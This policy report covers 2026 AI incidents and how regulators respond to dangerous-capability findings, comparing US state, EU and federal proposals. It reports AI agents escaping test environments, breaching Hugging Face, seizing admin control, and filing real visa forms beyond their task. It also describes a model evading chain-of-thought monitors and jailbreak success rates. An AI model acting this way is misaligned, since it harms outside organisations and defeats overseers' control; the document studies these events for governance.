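The attack is weaker evidence of what an ordinary customer's agent would do. OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT can cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. An attacker with an equally capable model without safeguards would not face that obstacle. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including freely downloadable ones, to become comparable soon.

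### Who told the authorities

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had also reported the break-in to law enforcement. Officials therefore seem to have heard first from the victim, when nobody knew whose agents were responsible.

On 20 July, OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents and told Hugging Face the same day. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted its part in what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident". It later found that the agents had also used exposed passwords or keys to enter accounts on four other services. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* adds that OpenAI notified EU authorities, and that California officials said the attack fell below the state's reporting threshold.

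OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. They repaired it, and testing resumed two days later. OpenAI missed or failed to act on these signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

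If OpenAI had told officials when agents first escaped its controls, they could have known about the problem six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI might have seen nothing to report, because no one outside the company had been harmed by late May.

Other companies disclosed incidents too, and most of these took longer to come out.

| What the agents entered or used | When | How it came out |
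|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI agents) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July |
| Three organisations (Anthropic models under test) | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July |
| Australia's Medicare portal | June | The Australian government learned of it in September |
| A US State Department visa site (an Anthropic model under test) | May to August | Anthropic disclosed it in October |

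Models that Meta and Google were testing also breached outside organisations. According to CNA, AI companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. A government that relies on voluntary disclosure will usually be reacting weeks or months after the event.

The State Department case was the mildest. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. As Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the model found the real form online and submitted it there when the practice page failed to load. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. The department said its systems had not been compromised. The model ignored the limits of its task without needing any hacking ability.

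### From High to Critical in seven months

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High in cyber if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI first applied this level in February 2026, to the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, as a precaution.

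OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out two ways a model can reach Critical. One is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many "hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them, all without human help. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was at this level. By 1 September OpenAI believed Astra had reached that level. The biology declarations of 2025 went no further than "cannot rule out", so officials now had a much firmer statement about a more dangerous level.

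OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on an existing test of building exploits. OpenAI worried that the problems had been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious browser flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then set Astra to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both by combining new flaws it had found.

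These results are impressive, but they cover only one browser and one operating system, not "many" critical systems, so outsiders can't confirm the rating from the published examples alone. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, or it may have relied on the second route to Critical. It had little reason to exaggerate, since the rating meant delays and tighter limits on a product it wanted to sell.

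Astra and the July attack were also more closely related than OpenAI's announcements suggest. The company said Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, and nothing contradicts that. But its technical report describes a separate test on 19 July, in which agents from another internal model took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. That model was "from the same family" as Astra, with different final training. The September announcement did not mention this.

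### The limits OpenAI set itself

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August it also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It held back one especially large training run until 28 August.

For the release on 3 September, OpenAI withheld Astra's most advanced hacking abilities from the general public. A small group of testers got access first, and security professionals were to get it later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also monitored what Astra did for customers and could stop tasks that looked unauthorised. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned this might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

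This arrangement was much like the one Anthropic had used for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it depended just as heavily on the safeguards in the public version.

In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around its hacking safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 therefore got past the model's trained refusals. Separate filters also check requests, so this doesn't mean that one attacker in 12 would succeed. Still, the public figures for Astra are a stronger reason to doubt a model's safeguards than the single narrow jailbreak that led officials to act against Fable 5.

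The monitoring also has a weakness, because it relies partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before acting. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it puts in these notes and can sometimes evade the monitors on sabotage tasks when testers tell it to try. OpenAI found that Astra breaks safety rules less often overall, but the evasion still matters because the company uses monitoring as a second defence when a model's training fails.

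### Two tests with opposite results

OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face attack. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym problems and placed a tempting target nearby, so that a model could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests when its normal safeguards were off, while Astra never did.

AISI got the opposite ranking. On 28 September it reported that in simulations, an early version of Astra with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off carried out a supply-chain attack that nobody requested in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such attacks reach a victim through software the victim trusts. The targets were outside the task.

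Both results could be correct. OpenAI modelled its trap on one known incident after strengthening Astra's training in response to that incident, so the test may be a poor guide to unfamiliar situations. AISI counted completed attacks, so if Sol often tried and failed, the gap would partly reflect a difference in skill rather than in inclination to attack. For victims, though, completed attacks matter more than attempts.

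AISI's result is the more worrying one for a government because it combines the dangers in the incidents and the rating. The Hugging Face agents had acted without instructions, and OpenAI had said Astra could attack hardened systems. AISI found that Astra itself carried out attacks nobody had requested, though only in a laboratory. AISI published the figures more than three weeks after the release.

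### The inquiries

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he asked 16 detailed questions and set a deadline of 1 October. He wrote eight days after OpenAI announced the Critical rating, but based his investigation on the attack and on the METR and Redwood findings. He accused OpenAI of letting the tests continue when it knew its agents were misbehaving.

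The METR and Redwood assessment doesn't establish that. It covered only 7 to 13 July, and the researchers did not look into what OpenAI's staff knew. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had set those dates. OpenAI's own report supports Hawley better, since staff saw the message board in June and let the test continue. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July repairs had not understood what the messages between agents meant.

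Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, also cited the attack and asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information that would let them assess OpenAI's models. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) suggests that lawmakers were also reacting partly to the public resignation that week of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, who said the leading companies cared more about beating rivals than about safety.

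The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, is a less clear case of a government response to the agents. An FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation to Reuters on 30 September, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. If so, the attack can't have prompted the investigation, though it may have given investigators more to examine.

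Australia held a hearing after the Medicare portal incident came to light. It was responding to an incident on one of its own public systems, and to learning of it about three months late. A rating that an American company gave its own model is unlikely to have prompted the hearing.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring describes four layers of oversight that the companies accepted:

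- controls inside the company that monitor models during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board, which hears from both.

The companies also promised to work to prevent their tools from starting to "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). This wording closely matches the summer's break-ins. None of the four layers depends on a model reaching a capability threshold, so a Critical rating would not change what a company has to do.

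The signatories were under pressure from inside the industry too. Earlier that month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for companies to slow the pace of new models, with support from Altman and Elon Musk. Trump repeatedly called such warnings a "hoax". The accord's subject probably came from the incidents and its form from Trump's dislike of regulation. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring see the accord as a step back from the June order and towards self-policing.

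The accord is voluntary and at first had no timetable. On 3 December the administration met the six companies and announced some deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees should also have met to review compliance by then. These deadlines make it easier to notice if a company does nothing. But each company still chooses and pays its own auditor, and nobody has announced a penalty for missing a deadline.

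### A task force and 20 visa forms

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other senior officials. According to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026), its work includes reviewing how the government learns of breaches and hacks, and recommending improvements within existing powers. Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", so safety is only part of the force's job.

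The task force's first case was Anthropic's visa applications. It told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. On 15 October it held its first formal meeting and put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, in charge of designing a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The meeting also started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

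Clayton cited the visa forms as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). He also rejected the idea that a company might escape blame because its agent acted independently, saying, "If your product does that, you are responsible". The possible reporting requirement can be tied to a particular incident more directly than any other response, because the official in charge made the connection himself.

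Oddly, the most harmless incident got the quickest response. The forms did no damage, while the Hugging Face attackers had taken private code. But the forms had ended up on a federal website, and Anthropic disclosed them in the same month that Trump created a task force whose duties included incident reporting. No such body had existed in July. The earlier break-ins had probably also made officials more inclined to see a small mishap as part of a pattern.

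The day after the meeting, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and one is to notify the government. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and breaks through the limits its operator set.

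That definition would cover the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had told its agents to exploit software but not to leave the test. It leaves out the Chinese-linked campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which people told Claude what to attack. The visa forms are a borderline case, because a company that wanted to stay quiet could argue that 20 incomplete applications aren't "significant".

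On 12 November, the task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, CNA reports. If a company doesn't know that its agents have escaped, or doesn't want to say so, the organisation they break into may be the only source of information about the attack. The Hugging Face case became public this way. But a 2015 law that protects businesses when they share such information was due to expire in December.

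The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force is meant to coordinate cases against foreign states, criminal groups and others who misuse AI. It is better suited to pursuing deliberate attackers than a developer that loses control of a test.

### A channel to Beijing

On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents, along with a wider dialogue. The channel's name suggests a link to the break-ins. If an AI agent attacked a Chinese network by accident, the attack could look like the work of the US government, so both sides would benefit from a quick way to explain what happened.

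There is little evidence beyond the name. Governments usually prepare summits well in advance, and Washington and Beijing had other reasons to talk about AI, including trade. Four days after the announcement, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. A government can agree to warn a rival about accidents while refusing to make rules with it, but the remark suggests that the channel was never meant to lead to joint limits on models like Astra.

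### Why officials left Astra alone

Anthropic had to switch Fable 5 off three days after release. OpenAI publicly stated when it released Astra that the model had reached the highest cyber level, but no comparable order followed. One possible reason is that OpenAI had warned of the danger almost four weeks before release, promised to test the model with government agencies and taken part in the voluntary review. Officials wanted these steps from a developer with a model at Mythos level.

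That can't be the whole answer, because the US government had also tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Officials changed their minds in June because Amazon reported a jailbreak, and they say Anthropic then refused to withdraw the model. No similar report about Astra became public in the days after its release. AISI's result came later and concerned a version with the filters off, so it did not show that a customer could get round them.

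Foreign access also mattered, because officials had been arguing with Anthropic over who could use Mythos. There is no sign of a similar dispute over Astra. OpenAI also had no quarrel with the Pentagon, and some favouritism remains possible.

"Critical" is a rating in OpenAI's own policy and has no legal force. Under that policy, the company decides whether its safeguards are good enough to release the model. The government's classified threshold would not have blocked the release either, because the June order is voluntary.

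By the autumn the administration was also responding to news of dangerous capabilities by strengthening defences. On 2 December the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA confirmed that American companies had made AI discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and urged industry to upgrade its systems faster. They announced no limits on the models concerned.

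The backlash against the Fable 5 order may have made officials more cautious. With Astra, the company was cooperating and officials could point to no known failure. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that OpenAI was by then asking Congress for mandatory rules based on capability. Under such rules, a rating like Critical would have consequences that the company did not choose.

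## Laws and proposals that set the trigger in advance

When US officials restricted Claude Fable 5 but not GPT-6 Astra, no law specified which evidence would count. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have tried to specify this in advance. Their laws cover help with biological weapons as well as hacking, whereas the NSA's threshold for covered frontier models covers only hacking. Under all four laws, the developer makes the first judgement about its own model. Only the EU's law lets an authority take a model off the market because of what it can do.

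### Three states with nearly the same wording

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' definitions of "catastrophic risk" virtually identical.

The Senate's text of the Illinois law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

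- provide "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The cyber wording covers a model that attacks on its own, but probably not one that helps a human hacker. In the Chinese-linked campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, people chose the targets and approved the main steps, so a similar campaign might fall outside the definition no matter how much damage it did.

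The biology wording excludes information that people could find in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer, as Anthropic did in defending Fable 5. This avoids the "boiling frog" problem, at least for written information. It's less clear how the exception would apply to a model that diagnoses a failed experiment from a photograph.

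The Illinois law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework setting out their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that apply when a model reaches them. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. California has similar duties, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

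None of this requires a company to ask permission before releasing a model. But a company must comply with the framework it publishes, so a voluntary promise to hold back a dangerous model becomes a legal duty. The company can still weaken the promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The states also require companies to report "critical safety incidents". Illinois gives them 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger. Its definition is narrow: a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model that deceives its developer counts only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. California has much the same definition, which helps explain why its officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below their reporting threshold.

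Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for regulation, testified to Illinois legislators that three leading companies had reported that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The company declarations of 2025 and 2026 did not lead to restrictions on any model, but they gave supporters of the Illinois law an argument from the industry itself. Illinois was also following California's example, so it might have passed a similar law without the declarations.

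### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage for a risk to count as systemic.

Most of the detail about weapons and hacking is in a Code of Practice from July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply. Signatories must assess the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and of large-scale cyberattacks. Both categories include the risk that a model significantly lowers the barriers for attackers or significantly increases the harm they can do. The cyber category therefore covers models that help human hackers, which the American states mostly leave out.

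Under the Code, a company defines its own tiers of risk and decides in advance which are acceptable. It sends the AI Office a report on each model and shouldn't release one whose risk it finds unacceptable. The Commission can disagree, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

### Federal bills with a power to stop a model

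Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the most detailed federal proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in July 2026. It uses the states' figures of 50 people and $1 billion. It adds "cyber" to the list of weapons, so a model that helps a person build a hacking tool could count. It covers only assistance "that is not publicly available". A developer could therefore argue that help from other companies' chatbots is already public, although a separate exception for information in the same definition rules out this comparison.

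The Commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. The process has several stages:

1. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside verifier. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary.
2. The secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, usually after giving the company a chance to fix the problem.
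3. The company could request a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order with evidence.
4. A final order would need a written finding. It would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding.

The bill would make this the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The provision seems to respond to the Fable 5 letter, which had no published finding behind it, but it might not prevent a similar letter. The Fable 5 letter cited foreign military intelligence users, and officials could argue that this is a separate ground for restriction. Courts would also be unable to review most challenges until the secretary issued a final order, so a shutdown as short as the 18-day Fable 5 controls could end before a judge reviewed it.

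The other main proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require large developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their systems. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes it as giving the Department of Homeland Security power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill itself is narrower, because the department could not give an order based on a dangerous ability alone. It would first have to decide that a "covered incident" had already occurred, such as unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage, interference with a shutdown instruction, or loss of control.

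Rep. Ted Lieu's bill doesn't count incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether it would miss an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which began in a test of an unreleased model. Officials could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents in that attack had left. But "other structured testing" has no such definition, and the bill covers companies that offer the technology to third parties, so lawyers could dispute whether it applies to an attack by an unreleased model.

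Public news of the Hugging Face attack can't have prompted the bill's wording, because the text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part. The attack, which Broadband Breakfast calls "the breach behind the bill", probably did draw attention to the bill.

Neither bill had become law by the end of November 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) had gone to Energy and Commerce. A major point of dispute is that the FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing laws like SB 53. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is working on a version that would override only weaker state laws, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Lieu also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can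 exceed. Lieu's party takes control of both chambers in January 2027, but President Trump could veto a bill.

Other proposals set different triggers. A 2025 bill would have required Energy Department testing and approval before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a proposal to permanently ban "superintelligence", which they defined partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. The ban would be a red line in the strict sense, since no safeguard would make such a model legal.

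### One finding under five sets of rules

Suppose a large American developer tests an unreleased model in a laboratory trial like the one in 2025. This time, 25% of novices with the model complete the harmless virus-related tasks, compared with 5% of those with only the internet. Nobody has made a weapon, and nobody has been hurt. Suppose also that all the laws and bills are in force and that the company has signed the EU Code.

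| Law or bill | Who judges the finding | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | The company, using its own risk tiers. The Commission can overrule it. | Stronger safeguards or no release if the risk is unacceptable, and a report to the AI Office |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | The company, using its own thresholds | The safeguards in its framework, and a published summary on release |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | The company. From 2028 an auditor checks whether it followed its framework. | Much the same as in California, plus a published audit summary |
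| FRONTIER Act | The company and its licensed verifier, then the Commerce secretary | A referral if the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary may then restrict the model. |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, but only after an incident | Nothing, because the result came from a structured test and caused no harm |

If the company released the model, it would probably have to report the finding in a public summary, but none of these laws would stop the release automatically. California and New York would rely on whatever the company had written in its framework. Because the difference is 20 points, a company whose threshold was a 25-point gain would not have to act on this result, while one whose threshold was a fivefold gain would, and both could be complying with the law.

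The FRONTIER Act's word "imminent" also suits biology poorly. A model that can attack computer networks could cause a disaster within hours of its release. A novice with a helpful model would still need materials, equipment and months of work, so it would be hard to call a disaster imminent on the day the trial ended. By the time the disaster was clearly imminent, an order against the model might be too late.

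The EU comes closest to a rule under which a test result determines whether a model can be released. But the company still makes the first decision, and the Commission would need enough expertise and confidence to challenge it.

### Karnofsky's if-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky proposes a tighter link between finding a dangerous capability and acting on it. In a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, he describes an "if-then commitment" as a promise that if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place. If they aren't ready, the developer delays releasing the model or even developing it further. Companies can make these commitments voluntarily, or regulators can enforce them.

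His main example is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer could release the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get that advice. It would also have to store the model securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that couldn't do both shouldn't release the model or even keep it.

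Setting the trigger in advance could appeal to people who disagree about how close the danger is, because safeguards would start only once the dangerous capability appeared. People who expect that soon can expect safeguards soon, while those who think it will never happen should expect to pay for little more than testing.

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes six capabilities that should trigger commitments of this kind. Two are advising a non-expert on making a chemical or biological weapon and helping a moderately funded state programme make far more damaging ones. The hacking capabilities are greatly strengthening such a state's cyber operations and greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software flaws. The other two are cheaper mass persuasion and the automation of AI research.

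Under one proposal, a tripwire ability should pose a plausible threat, require safeguards that are difficult to put in place, and possibly arrive soon. The criteria also include a substantial chance of more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real chance of more than $100 billion. The state laws use a lower figure of $1 billion. The damage should also stay high after society adapts. AI-assisted fraud might fail this test because banks would improve their fraud detection after the first incidents.

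That reasoning matters for hacking because Project Glasswing gave defenders time to repair their software, so a model that finds flaws may be less dangerous a few months after its discovery than on the first day. Hacking ability would reach an intolerable level if repairs could not keep up. None of the state laws or federal bills described here defines such a level. Karnofsky's tripwires don't either, because they trigger safeguards and allow release once those safeguards work.

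Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest test that evaluators could in principle run and use for key decisions, though it would be difficult and costly. For biology, the model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. If a model passed, he thinks the developer should assume there is a strong possibility that it is dangerous and act accordingly, because no practical test could settle the question. The imagined trial would fall somewhat short of a limit eval, because the participants had an equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials. But he also suggests leaving a buffer and acting when a model gets close to the tripwire, so a result of 25% against 5% would probably be enough to justify action.

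### Telling the government, and preparing for the call

Officials can't prepare for a dangerous model they never hear about, even if its developer has committed to installing safeguards. Coordinated disclosure is a proposal to inform them, modelled on the way researchers report software flaws privately before publishing them. Whoever discovers a dangerous capability would tell a designated government office. The office would check the evidence and pass it to the people who could prepare, such as network defenders or public health agencies, before the model became widely available.

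*California SB 53* (2025) states in its findings that reporting lets the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if dangerous capabilities emerge. Illinois's emergency management agency may forward incident reports to the federal government. But neither state's law specifies which defenders should hear about a new capability or how soon. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour referral would be faster, but the verifier would make one only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and defenders would want to hear much earlier.

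The clearinghouse in Trump's June order shares software flaws that AI models have already found. Disclosing capabilities would instead warn defenders that a model able to find many more flaws was coming. Companies would be reluctant to reveal trade secrets, and a leaked report could help attackers. Illinois partly addresses these concerns by exempting incident reports from its freedom-of-information law.

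Officials would also need to know how to respond to the warning. Advocates of AI emergency preparedness want governments to decide beforehand who is in charge, what powers they have and how to use them, and to practise the response, as they do for epidemics. The federal government had no such plans when it responded to Amazon's finding about Fable 5. Its response started with a remark on a phone call, and the model was eventually switched off for everyone.

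The AI Kill Switch Act has the most practical proposals. It would require Homeland Security to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities or moving essential services to an older version, and whether a shutdown might itself disrupt critical infrastructure. The FRONTIER Act would let an order apply only to certain users or purposes. These options would be useful only if the company had already built the controls. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it could not carry out a narrower order.

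According to Lau and colleagues, a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in Congress, with more than two dozen House members, plans to act as a rapid-response group when AI systems malfunction or are compromised. The caucus can gather information quickly but cannot issue orders.

### Precise figures and vague words

Critics of capability thresholds object to words like "significant", and the state laws have the same problem even though they use exact figures. A threshold of "more than 50 people" is also hard to apply to a model because it describes a future disaster, and no laboratory trial measures how many people a model will help to kill.

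If making a real weapon were ten times harder than the tasks in the imagined trial, the model would raise a group's chance of success from 0.5% to 2.5%, a gain of two percentage points instead of the trial's 20. The overall risk also depends on how many groups try. The laws use a "material" risk standard but don't specify how to judge from a trial's results whether the risk meets it.

Legislators can reasonably defend general wording. A law that named a particular test would encourage developers to train for it, and general wording lets regulators and courts deal with cases that nobody foresaw. The detail can go in rules that are easier to change. But someone still has to write those rules, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that one proposed federal framework relies on evaluation methods and qualified assessors that "do not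 yet exist". The FRONTIER Act partly allows for this, since the secretary needs a technical assessment only if the department has published suitable methods. Until it does, an order could rest on very little testing.

### Companies that grade themselves

Illinois goes further than California in checking companies' work. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and its payment can't depend on the result. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Carahsoft's vendor summary, *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are small for a company with revenue above $500 million, though the damage to its reputation might cost more.

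The Illinois auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework. A company that chose a threshold no model would ever reach could pass the audit every year. To address this, the FRONTIER Act would have the government set minimum requirements for frameworks and would have licensed verifiers judge whether the safeguards are adequate. The verifiers would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Their judgment could favor the company, since the company hires them and will also supply much of the evidence about the benefits.

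OpenAI's policies illustrate how much a trigger depends on who judges whether a model has met it. Karnofsky quotes its December 2023 framework, which allowed release only for models that scored "medium" or lower after safeguards. In September 2026 OpenAI rated Astra's cyber ability Critical and released it two days later. The 2023 wording might not have prevented the release, because the scores took safeguards into account and OpenAI judged how well those safeguards worked.

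### Lines that age

A fixed compute threshold becomes a worse guide to danger over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations will eventually do what only the largest models can do today. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller or less advanced models may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

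The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its compute and spending thresholds but not lower them. This would protect small companies from surprise regulation, but the thresholds could only become less cautious. The AI Kill Switch Act would be more flexible because Homeland Security would update its definitions every year.

Specialised biology models fall outside the American definitions. Evo 2, the largest known in 2025, was trained with about 1/44 of the computing needed to reach the 10²⁶-operation threshold. Even a much larger version might not be covered, because the state laws and the FRONTIER Act apply only to models designed for general use. A law could set a lower threshold for models trained on biological data, as Biden's 2023 executive order did.

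Capability thresholds go out of date more slowly, since helping a novice make a weapon will be just as dangerous in 2030. But the tests for these capabilities go out of date quickly, as happened with the virology benchmarks. Legislators could address this by defining the dangerous capability in law and requiring officials to review the tests at least once a year.

A trigger can also be too sensitive. Under the FRONTIER Act, any loss of control over a model would be a critical safety incident, even if it did no harm. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* reads this as requiring a federal report within 72 hours whenever a model escapes its test environment. Officials would then have learned about OpenAI's agents well before the agents reached Hugging Face, but reports of trivial escapes might also overwhelm a small office. The post also points out that the government would hear about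 many small incidents but could restrict a model only over a very large danger.

### Models that nobody can recall

Suspending a model works only if someone can still switch it off. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model privately. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would extend to modified versions and to later models trained substantially on the original's outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it wouldn't cover someone who had already downloaded the model and was working alone.

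The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not cover most free, downloadable models. It applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system they offer to others, and many developers of free models earn much less than that from them. Homeland Security could widen the definition, since the bill tells it to consider how developers make weights available. Even then, the department couldn't switch off a copy on someone's own computer.

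The trigger for open models therefore has to work before release. Karnofsky's commitment would do this, because a developer that publishes the weights can't ensure that determined users will fail to get dangerous advice. A model at the tripwire would have to stay closed until someone found safeguards that users could not remove. The drawbacks could be considerable. Open models let researchers examine AI independently, and they let hospitals or small companies run it without depending on a large supplier. A cautious buffer would also keep some harmless models closed.

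A rule like this would also have to apply to foreign developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* notes that the state's law covers developers that deploy a model even partly in Illinois, and the EU can regulate what companies offer in Europe. But neither Illinois nor the EU can easily stop a lab in China from posting weights online, so a trigger that covered only closed models would give defenders at most the few months before open models catch up.

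## How dangerous-capability results are framed for officials

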